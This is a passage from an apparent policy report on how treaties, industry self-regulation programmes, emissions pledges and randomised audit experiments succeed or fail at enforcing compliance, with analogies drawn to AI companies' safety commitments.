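The SALT agreements also illustrate the selection problem, because they required little. Downs and colleagues calculate that SALT II would have let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50–70%. The 1991 START treaty required much more, cutting warheads by about 40%. But the Soviet Union collapsed that year, and Russia might have cut its arsenal anyway.

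### Late destruction and hidden stockpiles

In the early 1990s, Chayes and Chayes worried that the Soviet successor states would lack the knowledge and money to destroy the weapons covered by START. The United States paid for much of the work, and by the end of 1996 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent all the nuclear warheads on their territory to Russia. The managerial remedy worked in this case, although Ukraine also held out for security assurances and compensation.

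The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, was a larger test of its members' capacity to comply. They declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, nearly all of it Russian or American, and promised to destroy it by 2007, or by 2012 with an extension. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

Destroying old nerve gas safely is slow and expensive. Russia needed foreign money, while American communities near the depots fought plans to burn the agents, and Congress ordered other methods for two sites. Both governments admitted they were late and let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the work. In 2011 the other members allowed them to continue past the deadline if they reported their progress. Neither government had much reason to cheat, since the old weapons had little military value.

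Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people. *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Syria joined under American and Russian pressure and to avert air strikes. Under that threat, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which foreign ships had removed by mid-2014.

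But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces went on using chemical weapons. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had attacked with sarin and with chlorine barrel bombs, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria and Russia denied this. The inspectors also said repeatedly they could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete.

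Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the UN Security Council. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase after a sarin attack in April 2017, but a year later Syrian forces used chlorine in the town of Douma. In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, according to the Oman Observer. They had never imposed this penalty on any member, and it did not persuade President Bashar al-Assad to declare what he had hidden.

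Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. In May 2026 they found a cache of undeclared chemical weapons, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. By then Syria had assisted with 32 inspection visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July. In September Syria announced the start of a destruction operation, according to Hadawe's *Olabi* (2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency.

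This sequence makes it unusually easy to tell inability from unwillingness. After almost fourteen years of war, the Syrian state was poorer and weaker than in 2013, yet it disclosed far more to the same inspectors under the same convention. Its new rulers had strong reasons to expose Assad's crimes and win foreign recognition. Penalties had not brought about this fuller disclosure, at least not directly.

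In these cases, governments that lacked capacity missed deadlines but did not hide the delay. A shortage of money can explain why a government still has a stockpile, but not why it leaves the stockpile off a declaration. An AI company that misses a deadline because it lacks staff should likewise be willing to say so, set a new date and show its progress.

### Treaties that had strong inspections

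The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles, and each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. These inspection rights ended in 2001, when both sides appeared to have eliminated their missiles.

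In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then said that its range was within the treaty's limit. It also claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. After almost five years of fruitless talks, the United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would withdraw from the treaty, and it left in August.

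The INF Treaty is a better example of a weak penalty than of inspections failing to prevent a breach, because inspections had ended by the time American officials detected Russia's missile tests. The strongest response available under the treaty was to leave it, which freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. A treaty between two parties has this problem whenever one of them no longer values the other's restraint.

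New START, in force from 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed 18 on-site inspections a year and required data exchanges twice a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. The parties suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. The United States formally accused Russia of noncompliance in January 2023, its first such accusation under the treaty, and Russia suspended its participation within weeks.

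New START had a commission for settling disputes, and the commission's predecessor had resolved disagreements under the first START treaty. But Russia had stopped attending, and its complaint had little to do with the treaty's wording. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Russia's conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms talks. Linkage had worked for the United States in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but here Russia used it to make inspections depend on the war in Ukraine.

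Neither account predicts this very well. Russia had the means to host inspectors, and the rules were clear. Russia also broke the rules openly, whereas a state seeking a military advantage would usually want to hide the violation. It promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits, although the United States could no longer send inspectors to check.

In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. Donald Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but the United States never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that American officials wanted a new agreement covering Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal.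 China refused to join the negotiations.

The commitment that remains is conditional. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that his country would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Each side can use satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile, so it has much less information than before to judge whether the other is keeping to the limits.

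In late September 2026 the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should already have begun. In November, Trump, Putin and China's Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). States can agree on that need much more easily than on a limit on warheads.

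### What follows detection

In a 1961 article, *After Detection—What?*, the strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of discovery alone does not deter a violator, who must also fear that the other side's reaction will outweigh the gains from the violation. Downs and colleagues cite him and use the same reasoning in their punishment model. Chayes and Chayes put more weight on exposure itself, because a party that expects to be caught also expects to gain less from cheating.

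The table compares how other governments learned of each violation and what they did about it.

| Case | First exposed by | Response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Defectors | Private diplomacy and a few site visits | Russia admitted the programme but kept its military laboratories closed |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellites | Linkage to future agreements | The Soviet Union dismantled it |
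| Syrian chemical attacks | Victims, journalists and investigators | Air strikes and loss of voting rights | Disclosure came only after Assad fell |
| Russian INF missile | American intelligence | Talks, then withdrawal | Russia kept the missile |
| Iran's nuclear programme | An exiled opposition group | UN sanctions and negotiations | Iran accepted limits in 2015 |

Routine inspectors were not the first to expose any of these violations, although they often confirmed them and supplied details. These cases make inspections look less useful than they are, because governments usually don't cheat at sites where they expect inspectors, and the violations that inspections prevent don't appear in case histories. Still, the cases suggest that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies matter as much as formal inspections when a violator can hide its activities elsewhere.

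The responses worked best when a government with leverage was willing to use it. Chayes and Chayes report that in the 1970s American pressure ended programmes to build nuclear reprocessing plants in South Korea and Taiwan. Both depended on the United States for protection. The international agencies have much less leverage. The OPCW can suspend a member's rights, but it and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have to refer serious cases to the Security Council, where a single veto can block action.

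Iran's case shows that punishment also has to end when the violation does, because a party has little reason to comply if it expects the same punishment either way. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, and IAEA inspectors found that it was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018 anyway and restored its sanctions, arguing that the limits were too weak and did not cover Iran's missiles or its part in regional conflicts. As those sanctions tightened, Iran began to exceed the limits.

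When an outsider catches an AI company breaking a promise, the equivalent questions are whether anyone penalizes the company and whether it then changes what it does. A critical report that had no consequences would be like most of the American findings on Japan's navy, which also had none.

### Leaving openly

Several of these commitments ended when a state announced its withdrawal. Japan gave notice before it left the naval limits, and the United States did so before leaving the INF Treaty. The United States also left the ABM Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice, because it wanted to build missile defences.

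American and Soviet arms treaties let either party withdraw on short notice if it judged that "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. These withdrawals were legal, so a count of violations does not include them, just as it does not include Canada's departure from the Kyoto Protocol.

Whether a state leaves a treaty or cheats on it seems to depend on how much it wants the other parties to keep complying. The Soviet Union benefited while other countries gave up biological weapons, so it had a reason to stay in the Biological Weapons Convention and hide its programme. The United States wanted missile defences more than it wanted to limit Russia's, so it could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The pattern is only rough, since Russia openly suspended New START while still wanting the United States to keep to the limits.

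AI companies that can rewrite their own safety frameworks can leave a commitment even more easily than states can leave a treaty. If they behave like states, they will more often announce a weaker rule than secretly break the old one.

### How far nuclear comparisons carry over to AI

Writers on AI policy disagree about whether any of this history applies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

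Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Bombs need rare physical materials, whereas software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Private companies lead AI development, which moves faster than international institutions usually do. Governments also disagree about the danger, and no AI event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima has settled the disagreement.

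Some defenders argue that verification is less difficult than it looks. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker's argument that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if governments focus on the specialised chips used to train large models and develop verification methods in advance. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. But researchers who favour controlling chips acknowledge that they are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Chip controls also become much less effective once someone publishes a trained model's weights.

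Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds. She argues that it can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss and helps people avoid repeating mistakes. One cautionary example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and rivals may take the same view of an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. Hatz also considers it useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

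It seems useful to ask which lessons of arms control depend on the technology. Methods for counting missiles do, so they carry over badly to software. Iklé's question about what happens after a violation is detected depends mainly on politics. A government that relies on trade with a rival or fears a wider conflict may hesitate to punish that rival, whether the violation involves a missile or an AI model.

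The comparison with arms control is weakest for companies' promises, because governments can inspect and punish companies far more easily than they can each other. The failures of arms control are therefore better evidence about agreements between the United States and China than about what a determined regulator could achieve at home. How companies behave when they promise restraint and no regulator monitors them is a separate question, and companies in other industries have made such promises.

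## Comparisons of firms inside and outside voluntary industry programmes

Companies in several industries have promised to do more than the law requires, often through a programme run by a trade association. If only some companies in an industry join, researchers can compare members with non-members. The selection problem remains, because companies choose whether to join. But there are far more companies than states to compare, and in some industries members and non-members are legally required to report the same data.

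### Responsible Care

The best-studied programme is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association launched in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In the United States, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

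Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. A company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it expelled no companies in the programme's first decade.

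King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that larger plants must file with the federal government. Their sample had 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and counted a plant as relatively dirty if it emitted more.

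Firms were more likely to be members if they had relatively dirty plants, were large, specialised in chemicals, or had names or brands that business students recognised. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction while falling behind its competitors.

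King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between firms, such as older equipment. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But this estimate relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that membership didn't help than that it did harm.

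### How weak firms borrow a good name

If outsiders can't tell good performers from bad ones, a heavy polluter has more to gain from joining a programme than a clean company does, because it shares the reputation that careful members pay to earn. Without a programme, each company responds to public pressure in its own way, and the differences give outsiders some idea of which companies are serious. When they all adopt the same code, those differences are harder to see, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". A member that has an accident can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

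The chemical programme does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies increased after a major industry crisis and decreased after the programme began. Some of that decrease might have happened anyway as memories of the crisis faded.

AI companies could use a pledge in the same way. Askell and colleagues point out that customers find it very hard to judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they may rely on signs such as a signature on a public commitment.

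### Correcting for who joined

King and Lenox's result could be biased in either direction by which firms chose to join. If firms joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, their slow progress may be due to that difficulty rather than to the programme. If they joined because they were about to clean up anyway, the programme's true effect was worse than it looked.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses instrumental variables to try to correct for this. The method requires something that influences whether a company joins but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study. For companies with several plants, the paper uses conditions at the other plants. Suppose regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up its plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway.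 Membership also covers Dow's plant in Louisiana, where the New Jersey regulators have no influence. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more than similar plants outside the programme, membership is a likely cause.

The data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were reducing pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions.

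The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't affect another. If Dow spent its clean-up budget in New Jersey and neglected Louisiana as a result, the programme would look more harmful than it was. The size of the estimate also depends on the sample and the measure. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked at pollution per employee in 2,735 plants and found increases of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. But neither paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

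The programme does appear to reduce accidents, but the estimated size of the benefit depends heavily on how one corrects for selection. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% of the same baseline.

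One plausible reason for the contrast is that an accident destroys a company's own equipment and halts its production, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. Members therefore had a reason to use what they learned about preventing accidents. If so, sharing good practice, a managerial remedy, works when companies already want the result.

### What outside certification added

From 2005, the association required members to have independent auditors certify them. King, who had argued for such checks, writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes also rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

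Third-party certification made no measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification began. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

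The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. According to an earlier draft by Vidovic and colleagues, certification required a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but set no limit on its emissions. By 2002, government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so the law already required many of the procedures that auditors were certifying. These studies can't show whether auditors who measured emissions would have done better. Randomised studies of auditors are better evidence on what makes an audit work.

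### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry went much further after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That year, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies, and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs this system with its power to fine a company or close its plant.

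The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits INPO with making nuclear plants much safer. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. But every operator joined INPO, which left no outsiders for comparison. The NRC was also tightening its own rules in those years, so INPO's share of the improvement could be large or small.

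At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, inspection and embarrassment among peers seem not to have been enough until the regulator acted. INPO criticised the plant's management privately for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO later sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

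King and Lenox report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has twice given its own assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In one case, the NRC ordered a shutdown. A chief executive with a poor INPO rating therefore risked regulatory action as well as an awkward meeting.

Still, the NRC had existed before Three Mile Island, so a regulator alone was not enough either. INPO's teams knew how well-run plants worked and could recognise poor management that broke no specific rule. The most likely explanation is that the inspections found problems and the prospect of a shutdown made executives fix them. But neither INPO nor the NRC noticed that acid was eating through the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers discovered the damage in 2002.

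Insurance probably mattered less, because a change in premiums is small compared with the revenue a company loses when a reactor is closed. Insurance can also make a company less careful, since someone else pays for part of the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's monitoring and other safety work outweigh this effect. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes a specialised insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally owned jointly by a few large developers. Each developer would then pay part of the cost of a competitor's disaster, and so would have a reason to inspect its competitors.

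AI companies would find it harder to copy the rest of INPO. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had local monopolies and charged regulated prices, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. There is also no AI regulator like the NRC that can shut down a model based on another company's inspection.

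### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing brands responded with two five-year programmes to inspect their suppliers' factories and make them safer. The brands made similar promises in both programmes, but outsiders could enforce only one of them, which allows a rare comparison.

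| | Accord on Fire and Building Safety | Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 brands, mostly European, and two global union federations | Nearly 30 brands, mostly North American |
| Factories | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Who could enforce a brand's promises | The unions, through binding arbitration | Only the other members |
| Repairs reported complete by late 2018 | About 90% | 93% |
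| Union arbitration cases against brands | Two, both settled | None, because unions had no right to bring one |

The Alliance described its members' agreement as legally binding too, but the brands had made it only with each other, so workers and unions could not enforce it against them.

Both programmes used the same penalty against factories, which may explain why their repair rates are almost the same. If an owner refused to make repairs, every brand in the programme had to stop buying from that factory. Each programme cut off more than a hundred factories this way. The Accord's legal force applied to the brands, so its effects are more likely to appear in how brands behaved than in repair rates.

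In 2016 the unions took two brands to arbitration under the Accord, accusing them of failing to make suppliers complete repairs on time and failing to help pay for the work. The tribunal ruled that it could hear the cases, and both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to repair more than 150 factories. The terms kept the brands' names secret, so the unions obtained money without publicly shaming anyone. The Alliance gave unions no comparable way to challenge a brand that didn't pay.

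The comparison of repairs is imperfect because hundreds of factories supplied brands in both programmes, and each programme accepted some of the other's inspections. If pressure from the Accord led a shared factory to install fire doors, the Alliance's figures improved as well. Brands also chose which programme to join. Several American companies avoided the Accord because they feared lawsuits at home, and their suppliers may have differed from the Accord's in size or wealth.

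Both programmes also measured their own progress. In 2016, labour groups that had helped to create the Accord accused the Alliance of describing factories that had missed repair deadlines as "on track". A 90% completion rate can also be misleading, because the remaining repairs may be the expensive ones, such as fire alarms or structural work.

Factories that supplied neither group came under a Bangladeshi government programme, and they had completed well under half of their repairs by 2018. They had no large foreign buyers threatening to leave, which fits the enforcement account. They were also smaller and poorer, and many rented their buildings, so the managerial account could explain the gap equally well. The Accord addressed both problems by requiring brands to ensure their suppliers could afford the repairs.

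### Threats and promises to self-police

Some companies promise a regulator directly that they will police themselves. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel followed industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which of those that made this promise complied better afterwards.

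Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had committed under an explicit threat of penalties or had poor compliance records.

Short and Toffel argue that many managers want to obey the law and that the style of enforcement can strengthen or weaken this motive. Regular inspections remind everyone of the rules and assure a careful company that its competitors face them too. An ultimatum gives a manager a reason to do whatever will end the threat, which may be just filing a report.

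Selection is another possible explanation. Willing companies volunteer early, so those that commit only after a threat are disproportionately reluctant, and they might have followed through even less without it. Researchers can adjust for past violations, but these are only a rough measure of a manager's attitude. The result on inspections has a similar weakness, because regulators don't choose at random which plants to inspect.

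The findings suggest that a government shouldn't treat a pledge it obtained by threatening a company as evidence that the company has changed, and that it would still need to inspect the company. They don't support replacing enforcement with trust, a conclusion Short and Toffel explicitly reject.

### Corporate emissions targets

Many companies have promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a certain year without joining a programme that could discipline them. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), published in *Nature Climate Change*, examines what happened to 1,041 firms' targets that ended in 2020. The firms had reported these targets to CDP, an organisation that collects companies' environmental data. Each target had run for more than three years and covered at least 80% of one main category of the firm's emissions.

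By the firms' own reports, 633 (60.8%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) missed them. The other 320 (30.7%) stopped reporting on the target without disclosing the outcome. Finnair, for example, didn't mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when 2020 arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

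Some of the 320 firms whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones. But of the missing targets whose results Jiang and colleagues could calculate from disclosed emissions, 63.2% would have failed. Only 15% of the 320 firms dropped their target in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain the disappearances. In the energy industry, only two firms reported a failure, while about 39% let their target disappear.

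Newspapers and other media covered only three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. The twelve firms that issued press releases about the outcome of their targets had all met them. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of those firms acknowledged the failure.

Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices after firms missed their targets, and no significant increase in critical coverage or in environmental proposals from shareholders. Environmental ratings didn't generally fall either. The same firms had received better ratings and more favourable coverage when they announced their targets, so a company could benefit from announcing a target with almost no penalty for missing it.

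With only 88 failures, the study could have missed small penalties. Publicity may also hurt companies. In the days around news articles on their missed targets, the share prices of Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell by about 6% and 4% relative to their expected levels. Two cases are weak evidence. All three firms whose failures reached the news had admitted them in their own reports. If reporters rely on such admissions, companies are penalised for honesty and can avoid the penalty by staying silent.

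Targets also disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or carbon pricing. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms there face more pressure to succeed, so quietly dropping a target does them less harm than admitting failure. A rule that penalises missed targets would need to count targets that disappear as missed.

The study doesn't compare these firms with similar firms that had no target, so it can't show whether setting a target reduced emissions. It also leaves out firms that didn't report to CDP. Those firms may be less open than the ones that did, so the true share of forgotten targets could be higher.

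Investors may be better at judging a promise when a company makes it than at noticing when the company breaks it. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) used generative AI to identify 2,417 announcements of emissions targets. Share prices tended to fall after the announcements, and fell further when the company gave more credible details. Companies with larger falls in share price later cut their emissions more. This fits the idea that investors recognised the deeper commitments as expensive and expected the companies to keep them.

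## Field experiments on audits and rule-following

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by choosing at random which companies face a stricter regime. Willing and reluctant companies are then equally likely to face it, so if there are enough companies, a large difference in later behaviour between the two groups probably comes from the regime. This works even for traits nobody can measure, such as the private intentions at issue in the dispute over the IMF's Article VIII.

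Field experiments are difficult because someone has to be able to impose the random assignment. In one set of experiments, economists worked with a state regulator in India. In another, political scientists posed as customers, so the firms didn't know anyone was testing them.

### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. On paper, an audit firm can't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and can lose its licence for a false report.

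Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants, most of them textile factories. By lottery, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 got a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A common fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work.
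- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, audit reports were often false. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper measurements at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the readings. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and other airborne particles, but when the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' reported readings were just under the limit, which made plants look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

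The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the terms on which they worked, not from selecting more honest or more skilled auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. For one common measure of water pollution, at plants whose wastewater gets no further treatment, a change of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit is 30. Much of the estimated reduction comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

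The new audit system reduced pollution more than the old one, but compliance hardly changed. The share of readings within the legal limit was 57% under the old system and 60% under the new one, a difference that could easily be chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. The worst polluters were therefore the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported honestly, and they made nearly all the reductions. This fits Iklé's argument about arms control that detection deters violations only if it has consequences. Better audits may also have come with better advice on pollution control, but that wouldn't easily explain why the moderate violators didn't change.

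The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but this is a comparison over time, not between randomly assigned groups. The parts also seem to depend on each other. An auditor who relies on a plant for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if someone occasionally checks the readings, and an auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the money without reporting accurately.

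In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hires its own auditor. This conflict of interest may partly explain why outside certification did so little for the American chemical industry. The same conflict arises when an AI developer picks and pays the outsiders who review its risk reports. Rechecking a test for dangerous capabilities would be harder than rechecking a pollution reading, which a second engineer can repeat with the same equipment, because the test's result depends partly on how hard the testers try to bring those capabilities out.

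Honest auditors also can't help with companies that submit no audit. About three in ten plants failed to submit one each year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it, and the new system made no significant difference to that share. Some were exempt or said they were. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, the plants that submitted no audit were especially dirty. Similarly, companies in the study of emissions targets stopped reporting on targets they were likely to miss.

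### More inspections of the same kind

If detection is the problem, a government might send more inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this with the same regulator by doubling the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

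The chosen plants complied only slightly more than the others, even though the policy succeeded on the usual administrative measures. They were more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation for a violation.

The likely reason is that the experiment required the extra visits to be random, so many of them went to plants whose violations were too small to bring a serious penalty. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. In a 2014 draft, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much, on average, as one in the comparison group. They later calculated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a model of how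 plants and the regulator behave, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

The two Gujarat experiments used randomness for different purposes. Assigning auditors at random stops a plant from choosing a lenient one. Choosing plants to inspect at random wastes visits if a few plants cause most of the pollution and the regulator has some idea which they are. The Gujarat regulator had only a rough idea, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. For AI, the number of audits or inspections a developer undergoes is therefore a poor measure of how much they constrain it.

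### Requests for anonymous companies

The plants in Gujarat knew the limits they were breaking. The managerial account applies better to firms that don't know the rules, and a large experiment on shell companies included many such firms.

A shell company has no real business but can hold assets and bank accounts. If nobody can trace its owner, it is useful for bribery and money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, therefore requires governments to make sure authorities can identify the real owners. In practice, this depends on the small firms that set up companies for a fee, which are supposed to check who their clients are.

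For *Anonymous shell companies* (2017), Allred, Findley and colleagues posed as consultants from eight rich countries with little corruption. From 2011 to 2012, they sent 2,161 emails to 1,639 incorporation firms in 176 countries. They asked to set up a company confidentially and asked what identity documents they would need. They counted a firm as fully compliant if it requested certified photo identification. The wider project included more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms, according to Griffith University's *Global Shell Games* (2012).

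The experiment varied the wording of the emails. Some emails didn't mention the international rule, and others explained it. A third version added that violations could bring legal penalties, and a fourth added that most countries had accepted the rule and that reputable businessmen want to "do the right thing". In the last two versions, the consultant still asked to avoid identifying himself.

| Content of the email | Firm asked for certified photo ID | Firm asked for no photo ID | No reply |
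|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the rule | 19.5% | 8.4% | 44.8% |
| The rule | 16.8% | 8.1% | 49.5% |
| The rule and possible penalties | 16.4% | 7.4% | 48.6% |
| The rule and an appeal to norms | 16.0% | 9.8% | 50.0% |

The remaining firms asked for uncertified identification or refused the business. None of the messages increased compliance, and the small decreases could be chance.

This counts against at least the simplest form of the managerial account. In a later survey, about 70% of firms were unaware of the international standards, but telling firms about the rule didn't make them follow it. A defender of that account could fairly reply that a sentence in a stranger's email is a poor substitute for training from a regulator.

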